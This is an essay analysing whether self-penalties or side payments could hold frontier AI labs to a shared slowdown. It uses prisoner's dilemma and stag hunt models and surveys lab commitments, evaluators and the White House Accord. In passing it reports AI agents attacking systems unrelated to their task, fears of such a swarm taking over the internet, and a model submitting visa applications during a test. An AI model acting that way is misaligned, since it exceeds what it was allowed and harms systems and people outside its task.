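# Can self-imposed penalties, rather than side payments, sustain safety agreements among frontier AI labs?

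## The race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people at these labs would like the industry to move more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing how competition pressures each company not to slow down alone. The labs could agree to slow down together, but each would have to trust the others to keep their word.

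Economists have studied two ways of making such a promise worth keeping. With a side payment, a lab commits in advance to transfer something of value to a rival, depending on what the labs then do. With a self-penalty, a lab commits in advance to destroy a set amount of its own payoff if it breaks the agreement, and nobody else receives what it gives up. Whether self-penalties can sustain a safety agreement, and whether they do so better than side payments, depends largely on what kind of game the labs are playing.

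### The two-player game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, concerns two suspects whom the police question separately. In the version used in *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026), a mathematical paper on self-penalties, each suspect serves one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Fligler scores each outcome as 11 minus the years in prison, so a higher number is better.

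| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays silent** | 10, 10 | 1, 11 |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 11, 1 | 6, 6 |

The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff. If player 2 stays silent, player 1 gets 11 by confessing and 10 by staying silent. If player 2 confesses, player 1 gets 6 by confessing and 1 by staying silent. Confessing is therefore a dominant choice, meaning it is best for a player whatever the others do. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both confess and get 6 each, although each would have got 10 if both had stayed silent.

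A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual confession is one, since a suspect who alone switched to silence would drop from 6 to 1. Mutual silence is not, since a suspect who alone switched to confessing would go from 10 to 11. (The definition looks at one player at a time; a stricter one, strong Nash equilibrium, also covers groups that change their choices together.)

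A game is a prisoner's dilemma when its four payoffs, which textbooks label T, R, P and S, fall in a particular order. The temptation to defect on a cooperating partner (T, here 11) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (R, 10), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (P, 6), which exceeds what a player gets by cooperating with a defector (S, 1). If any two of them swap places, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and most of the argument about AI races is about which order the labs' payoffs follow.

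### Three labs

Suppose three equal labs have agreed on a safe speed of development. Each can pace, which means keeping to the agreed speed, or race, which means breaking the agreement to go faster. Pacing need not mean a halt. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the word for a speed that leaves companies enough time to align and safeguard their models (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The payoffs are these:

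| Labs that race | Each racing lab gets | Each pacing lab gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 30 |
| One | 13 | 6 | 25 |
| Two | 14 | 1 | 29 |
| Three | 5 | – | 15 |

Each number combines a lab's revenue, its position against its rivals, and the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin it along with everyone else. The figures are invented to illustrate three cases. If one lab races, it wins customers and a technical lead from two rivals that stay in business, and gets 13. If two labs race, they leave the third with almost nothing and divide what it loses, so each gets 14. If all three race, nobody gains a lead and everybody bears the extra danger, so each gets 5.

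A lab that races gets 13 instead of 10 if both rivals pace, 14 instead of 6 if one rival races, and 5 instead of 1 if both race. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, and in the only Nash equilibrium all three labs race and get 5 each, although they would all prefer the 10 they would get if everyone paced. Universal pacing also has the largest total payoff, so the labs could not do better by letting one or two of them race and sharing the gains. The table leaves out harm to people outside the labs, so an outcome that is good for the three companies may still be bad for the public.

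### How researchers have modelled the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of the race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all.

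Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the width of the range over which capabilities vary. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. Lowering safety also makes disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*). With three teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is two in three. Halving the enmity halves that risk. If μ is at least *en*, lowering safety adds too little to the chance of winning, and the teams take full precautions.

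Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described the race as a collective action problem: all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes that it does better by defecting. Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, but there liability, regulation and consumer pressure have put a floor under safety. The authors, all then at OpenAI, thought those forces weaker in AI. They also wrote down when cooperation is rational. Let *p* be the probability that the other company cooperates. A company should cooperate if

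*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect. Anything that raises *p*, *a* or *b*, or lowers *c* or *d*, helps. In the three-lab example trust achieves nothing by itself, because a lab that is certain of both its rivals still prefers 13 to 10. Legal scholars have taken up the same account; Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, rests a case for looser antitrust rules on it.

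*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the possible stakes with an economic model of three labs. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4 percent. The labs race because a faster lab is more likely to win the commercial prize, and each lab considers only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. If one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down, but not to the same pace.

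These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for real labs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to race at that speed. The model can therefore show how much labs might lose by racing, but it is not evidence that they are racing.

### Is it a dilemma or a problem of trust?

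The main objection to modelling the race as a prisoner's dilemma is that racing may not be a dominant strategy. If racing is dangerous enough, a lab that races alone endangers itself, and may prefer to pace as long as the others do. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The reward R exceeds the temptation T, and there are two Nash equilibria, one where every lab paces and one where every lab races. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence has this form, which it calls a trust dilemma.

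The three-lab example becomes such a game if one payoff changes. Suppose a lab that races alone gets 9 instead of 13, because the added danger outweighs the value of its lead. If both rivals pace, a lab now prefers to pace, which gets it 10 rather than 9. It still prefers to race if it expects even one rival to do so, since racing then gets it 14 and pacing only 6.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how the risks combine. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) considers two parties who must each decide whether to let AI systems start designing their own successors. People at an AI safety meeting in October 2026 had described this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, and others there had objected. On Conitzer's analysis, it is a prisoner's dilemma if the risks of the two launches add up and a stag hunt if they do not. The reason is that if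 one launch already brings the whole danger, a party loses nothing by launching second but a great deal by launching first.

By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit all players equally. The loss from the catastrophe then appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the choice between deploying and waiting, so a greater danger deters nobody. This seems right for a lab convinced that someone else will cause the catastrophe anyway, but it is much less convincing for a leading lab, whose own restraint would lower the risk it faces.

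Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the level of risk decide the matter. Two firms choose their speed of development from moment to moment, each seeing what the other does. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and whenever the leading firm is above the threshold both run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome turns on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

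- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather slow down together than race. But a leader that slows down while its rival never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately.

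The lower cutoff is also where joint pacing becomes better for the firms than joint racing. In this model, firms that can see each other's progress without delay can therefore sustain pacing whenever they both prefer it, without a contract, because each knows the other will respond to a breach by racing. The dilemma returns when firms keep their newest models to themselves, so that rivals see their progress only after a lag. At intermediate risk, firms that both prefer pacing can then sustain it only if the lag is short enough. Labs do use models internally before releasing them, which I think supports the pessimists, if anything.

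When the risk is low, there may be nothing for an agreement to solve. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses per-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Unsafe development is dominant, but two unsafe players also do better than two safe ones, which makes the game a deadlock. Mutual safety gives a higher total payoff only when the maximum risk a player can accumulate over the whole race exceeds about 13 percent. The type of game may also depend on what the agreement covers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

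The lab leaders' public statements do not settle whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours. But a lab has reason to applaud general restraint in either game, because it prefers the payoff of 10 when all labs pace to the 5 when all race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", which is also compatible with both games. A lab's refusal to slow down first would not prove much either, since a lab that distrusts its rivals races in a stag hunt too. Better evidence would come from a lab that is sure its rivals are pacing, because it would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but would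 pace in a stag hunt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced agreement fails even among labs that trust each other completely, and a penalty must exceed the 3 that a lab gains by racing while the others pace. The stag hunt version removes that gain, so labs need no penalty if they all expect one another to pace.

Each lab does need a lot of confidence that its rivals will pace, however. Suppose a lab thinks that each of its two rivals will pace with the same probability, independently of the other. With the lone racer's payoff at 9, that probability has to exceed about 94 percent for pacing to be the better choice, because pacing instead of racing gains the lab only 1 if both rivals pace and loses it 8 if only one of them races. A self-penalty of 4 for racing lowers the threshold to about 62 percent, and the same penalty on the rivals gives the lab more reason to expect them to pace. A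 fairly small penalty can therefore be useful in a stag hunt, as a form of reassurance.

Askell and colleagues point out that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not vice versa. The original table, with its payoff of 13, is therefore the harder test for a self-penalty.

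## Safety agreements that AI developers have proposed and signed

In the three-lab example, an agreement to pace holds only if a lab that breaks it loses more than the 3 it would gain by racing alone. AI developers have made several public promises about safety since 2018. None of the main ones includes a penalty, and most do not limit the speed of development.

| Promise | Who made it | What they promised | Who checks |
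|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | OpenAI | To stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building highly capable AI | OpenAI |
| White House voluntary commitments (2023) | 15 companies, later 16 | To test models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks | No one in particular |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish a safety policy, and not to develop a model whose risks they cannot contain | Mostly the companies |
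| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Anthropic | To report on risks, and to delay development in some circumstances | Anthropic, with some outside review |
| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | To give outside evaluators access much like an employee's | The evaluators |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies | To set up four layers of controls and audits | Company teams, an outside auditor and a board committee |

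### Promises from 2018 to 2025

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it loses nothing if it decides that no rival qualifies. The clause resembles a side payment more than a self-penalty because the help would go to another lab and depend on how that lab behaves, but it lacks the binding force of either.

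The Biden administration collected a broader set of promises in 2023. Fifteen companies had made them by the end of that year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The promises included letting outsiders test models before release and protecting the models from theft. These promises did not limit how fast the companies could develop AI.

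Sixteen companies came closer to a pacing agreement at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a policy setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, four more companies had joined and twelve companies had published policies. Eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development. Meta, for instance, wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting a model's release but not its development.

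These policies specify when to slow down. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two labs with equally dangerous models might reach different conclusions about whether to stop. All twelve policies also have provisions for updates, so a company approaching its limit can change it.

California has since made such policies partly enforceable by law. Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is very small for companies of this size. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a millionth of the company's value. A developer can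 also lawfully revise its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

A policy that a company writes for itself also has no effect on its rivals. Two AI governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing in 2023 to address this. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. The developers would then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to enforce the scheme: public pressure, a contract among the developers, a single auditor they all use, and a legal requirement.

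The scheme's main advantage is that a lab that reports a dangerous result does not fall behind, because its rivals stop too. The lab therefore loses less by reporting honestly than it would under a policy that binds only one lab. A lab could still do better by continuing in secret while the others paused, just as a lone racer gets 13 instead of 10 in the example. A self-penalty would fit most naturally in the version that uses a contract among developers. No group of labs appears to have adopted any version of the scheme.

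### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of this kind, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models required, regardless of what other companies did. In the three-lab example, a lab that keeps such a promise while both rivals race gets 1 instead of the 5 it would get by racing too.

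In version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise and separated the steps it will take alone from the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to publish goals for its safety work and regular risk reports, some of them with outside review.

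The remaining pause commitment therefore applies when slowing down harms a lab's position least, because a leader can lose some time and still be ahead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead. It may have made the change in good faith, since a lab that sincerely wants every lab to slow down may still see no point in doing so alone. But the change shows a weakness in promises that a lab makes only to itself. Anthropic could cancel the old promise without anyone's consent, and it risked only some of its reputation by doing so. A self-imposed penalty would have to be one that the lab could not cancel after signing.

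### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Seven months later, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the labs slow down together. He gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that process could outrun people's ability to control it. A swarm of AI agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if the labs used the time to work on alignment.

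His plan has three steps, which the labs and governments need not take strictly in order: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies, and global coordination.

A lab can install embedded evaluators without anyone else's agreement, and in the essay Anthropic committed to doing so. The evaluators would come from an outside organisation such as METR and would have offices, access badges and company laptops, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described. They would verify that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to pace. Rivals have little reason to trust a promise if they would never learn of a breach. The evaluators' tasks do not include punishing breaches.

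The slowdown would come mainly from coordination among democracies, whose AI companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks some of this will need government support because it is legally difficult, most obviously under antitrust law. He also thinks that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, projects there would pull ahead.

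Global coordination would include those countries. ABC News lists several possible agreements, which Amodei ranks by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have governments test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. An even harder one would set a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent.

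### What the other labs agreed to

The heads of the other leading labs differed in how much they promised in reply. According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction and said the details needed working through. Sam Altman went furthest, agreeing that the labs need to pace the frontier and saying that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators. He also said OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

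None of these replies set a speed. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear whether the labs even agreed on what "slow" meant. Disagreement would be a serious problem for any contract with a penalty, since a court or an auditor cannot find that a lab went too fast unless the labs have agreed on a limit.

Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. The delay may burn a good deal of money, but OpenAI bears that cost whether it paces or races, while a self-penalty falls on a lab only if it breaks an agreement. The delay may be evidence that Altman is sincere, but it does not make racing less profitable.

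David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, took a harder line the same night. He effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier development voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposals were either an election-season stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the regulated companies.

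A refusal by one lab acting alone would prove little, since a sincere lab also loses by pacing while its rivals race. But Sacks was addressing two labs, and for two labs the dare has more force. If two of the three labs pace and the third races, the two pacing labs get 6 each, slightly more than the 5 each would get if all three raced. With payoffs like these, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain by pacing together even if nobody joined them. The difficulty is that either of them could then break the deal and race alongside the third lab. With two labs racing, the one that broke the deal would get 14 instead of 6, and the one that kept it would be left with 1. They would need some way to hold each other to it, and a private contract with penalties is one way that would not require a new law. (Whether real payoffs look like this is much less certain. The benefit to the two labs depends on how far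 ahead the third one gets.)

### Monitoring without a fine

Amodei supports embedded evaluators by comparing them to government bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the comparison leaves out two things that make bank supervision work: the government requires banks to accept supervisors, and it backs their findings with large fines. Without that requirement and those fines, he argues, this sort of monitoring fails.

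Karpf also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If its investors end up paying evaluators similar salaries, the evaluators will depend on the company they are supposed to check, but if they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the result would resemble the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than it would resemble modern banking. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

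Amodei calls on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's step. Karpf objects that Anthropic is asking for regulation that would give it an advantage by requiring its rivals to do what it already does. He would prefer regulators who hold the industry liable for the harm it causes. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy gives this expectation some support.

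A self-penalty could meet the first of these objections. If a lab signed a contract to forfeit a large sum when evaluators found a breach, it would face a fine even without a regulator, although a court might still have to enforce the contract. But the contract would also worsen the problem of independence, because a lab that stands to lose billions from an unfavourable report has far more reason to pick lenient evaluators, or to offer them jobs, than a lab that stands to lose only some goodwill. Somebody other than the lab would probably have to choose and pay the evaluators.

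### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (whose AI business used to be called xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own frontier safety policies, did not sign.

The companies agreed to set up what the Accord calls four layers of controls and audits:

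1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

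The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

The Accord, reproduced almost in full in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), contains no penalty for a company that ignores it and gives nobody the power to impose one. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. The lab leaders had been calling for slower development only two weeks before, but the text does not limit its speed, so a company could comply with all four layers and still race.

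The Accord might still be useful if the race is a stag hunt, because outside audits could supply some of the trust the labs need without any penalty. But under the Accord, the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board and don't have to be shown to rivals or the government, so a lab would learn little about whether the others were complying.

People's reactions to the Accord were in line with their earlier positions. Basu reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

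### From the Accord to December 2026

The main development since then has been a government task force to follow up the Accord. Trump announced it, under the name Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October the task force had told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This is at least a threat, but a lab deciding whether to race cannot weigh it against the gains without some idea of the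 punishment.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the companies' commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of its independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

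The dates make the Accord easier to check. Anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor, but whether its internal controls are "robust" is largely a matter of opinion. Missing a deadline would be embarrassing, and it might hurt a company politically if it depends on the government's goodwill. But the deadlines are for setting up controls, and none of them limits how fast a company may improve its models.

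The government also has little power to slow a lab down by other means. An executive order from June 2026 lets national security agencies examine the models most capable of hacking before release, but companies take part voluntarily and the agencies cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. State and federal drafts also include requirements for internal controls and outside audits, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). As of early December, neither the task force nor the companies appear to have published a shared rule for when a lab must slow down.

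### Bonds, escrow and equity

A lab could back its promise financially by posting a bond, which it would forfeit if it broke the agreement. It could also place money in escrow with a third party until the agreement ended, or pledge some of its own shares. Companies in other industries routinely use such arrangements. Builders, for example, often post a bond that pays out if they fail to finish the work.

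Neither the frontier labs nor the US government appear to have publicly proposed that labs put up money or shares in this way against a breach of a safety agreement. Neither the Accord nor the commitments of 3 December include such a provision.

One reason may be that the labs have not yet agreed on anything precise enough to attach a bond to. The most suitable existing promise is probably a condition for halting development, such as Meta's, because it describes an event after which the company must stop. To support a bond, such a condition would have to be the same for every lab, no lab could be free to rewrite it, and an outsider would have to decide whether a lab had met it. The auditors that the six companies are due to hire by 31 December could in principle make that decision, if their contracts allowed them to report a breach to someone other than the company that pays them.

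## Paying rivals to cooperate, and what goes wrong

When a builder forfeits a bond, the customer normally gets the money. If a lab forfeited a bond for breaking a safety agreement, the money could likewise go to the labs that had kept to it, which would make the bond a side payment. A side payment can be a reward that one player pays another for cooperating, or a fine that a player pays the others if it defects.

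The case for such payments goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. He argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, people who harm one another will agree on an efficient outcome, one with the largest possible total benefit. In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farm and do more damage than they are worth to the rancher. Even if the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep fewer of them, and both gain. Only the rancher does harm in this example, whereas in a race between labs each lab endangers all the others, which makes a bargain harder to reach.

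### How payments make cooperation an equilibrium

Jackson and Wilkie (2002), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, describe two people who can each spend 5 to provide one unit of a public good that both enjoy. The first unit is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3, so someone who contributes alone ends up with 4 − 5 = −1.

| Who contributes | Payoffs without payments | Payoffs if each rewards the other with 2 |
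|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only player 1 | −1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Only player 2 | 4, −1 | 2, 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without payments this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both players get 0 when they could each get 2 by contributing. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the rewards cancel out and each still has 2. A player who stops contributing saves 2 overall but loses the reward of 2, so gains nothing. Mutual contribution is now a Nash equilibrium, and with rewards slightly above 2, a player who stopped would be worse off.

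A fine can have the same effect. Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, worked out how large it has to be when a player pays it for defecting on a cooperator. It must at least equal what the payer gains by defecting. It must also be no larger than the harm to the other player, who would otherwise prefer to be betrayed and collect the money. In the dilemma of the two suspects, a suspect who confesses while the other stays silent gains 1 and costs the other 9, so any fine from 1 to 9 would work if the suspects could pay each other in the same units. (They could not, of course, since Goranko and Turrini (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations*, point out that one prisoner cannot offer to serve another's sentence.)

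Qin's upper limit resembles a rule of contract law. Common-law courts enforce a sum the parties fixed in advance for a breach, unless it appears to exceed the actual harm. A fine within Qin's limits would pass that test in principle, but two labs might find it very hard to agree on how much harm a few months of racing had done.

### Offers that undo one another

Rewards of 2 would solve the public goods problem, but the players have to be willing to offer them. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, both players announce binding promises at the same time, before the game begins. A promise can depend on anything either player does. The players know all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing to write, and a court enforces every promise.

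Suppose player 2 has promised the reward of 2. Player 1 can now do better than to promise 2 in return. It can offer to pay player 2 1.1 for each unit that either of them contributes. Having to pay for its own contribution makes contributing unattractive to player 1, and so commits it to holding back. If player 2 contributes, player 1 now gets 2.9 by holding back and 1.8 by contributing. If player 2 does not, player 1 gets 0 by holding back and −0.1 by contributing. Player 2 can see that player 1 will hold back, so it contributes, because that gives it 0.1 instead of 0. Player 1 has raised its payoff from 2 to 2.9, but the players' combined payoff has fallen from 4 to 3.

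Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a general test based on a player's solo payoff, the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. With two players, an outcome can last only if each gets at least its solo payoff. Otherwise, a player could cancel the other's promises by promising the same sums back, then add promises of its own. In the public goods example, each player's solo payoff is 3. The largest total payoff is 4, so the players cannot both get 3, and no efficient outcome lasts.

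In a symmetric two-player prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the largest total, payments can sustain cooperation if and only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator (T − R) is no larger than the loss from cooperating with a defector (P − S). In the public goods example the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, so payments fail. In the suspects' dilemma the gain is 1 and the loss is 5, so payments can succeed. Whether payments can work between two labs in a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order.

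Free contracting can even spoil a game that has a good equilibrium without it. In the following game, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Up and Left together form an equilibrium with the largest total, 4. But player 1 would rather have the 3 it gets from Middle and Centre. It can promise to pay player 2 4 units if it ever plays Up or Down, which commits it to Middle, and add a reward of 0.1 for choosing Centre. Player 2 then chooses Centre, and player 1 gets 2.9. Player 2 can do the same to reach Down and Right. Each player can secure almost 3 if the other promises nothing, but a total of 4 is too small to give both that much. Jackson and Wilkie show that none of the game's original equilibria survives; the players can only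 randomise over what to promise.

The result is much less damaging with at least three players, because payments can then sustain any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Universal pacing qualifies, since it gives each of the three labs 10, while universal racing gives each 5.

A lab's commitment to pacing is harder to undo when it has two rivals than when it has one. The lab can commit itself by promising to pay each rival a large sum if the lab races. A single rival can cancel that commitment by promising to return the money. If there are two rivals, one that wanted to cancel the commitment would have to pay the lab both sums after receiving only one.

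The proof uses very large fines. In the three-lab example, a lab that raced alone would owe each rival 28, twice the most any lab can earn. A lab would also owe the fine if it kept pacing after a rival had raced, because the threat of a return to universal racing helps sustain the agreement. Smaller fines might well be enough in practice. A more serious limitation is that with three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game, including universal racing, remains an equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that labs deviate one at a time, and Jackson and Wilkie expect results closer to the two-player case if groups can deviate together.

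Their objection therefore applies most strongly to a deal between two labs, such as the one David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to make. Two labs could avoid the problem by leaving deposits with a neutral party, who then counts as a third player, or by signing a joint contract that rules out further contracts between them. Taking turns to make offers would not help if each lab could still respond to the other's latest offer.

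### Who ends up with the gains

Even when rewards produce cooperation, they may change who benefits from it. Fligler gives an example in which the two players face different temptations.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 7, 5 | 2, 9 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 9, 1 | 3, 2 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gains 2 by defecting (9 instead of 7). If player 1 cooperates, player 2 gains 4 by defecting (9 instead of 5). Player 2 must therefore offer a reward of more than 2 for cooperating, and player 1 must offer more than 4. Suppose player 2 offers 3 and player 1 offers slightly more than 4. Both now cooperate, but player 1 pays more than it receives, so its payoff falls from 7 to slightly less than 6, while player 2's rises from 5 to slightly more than 6.

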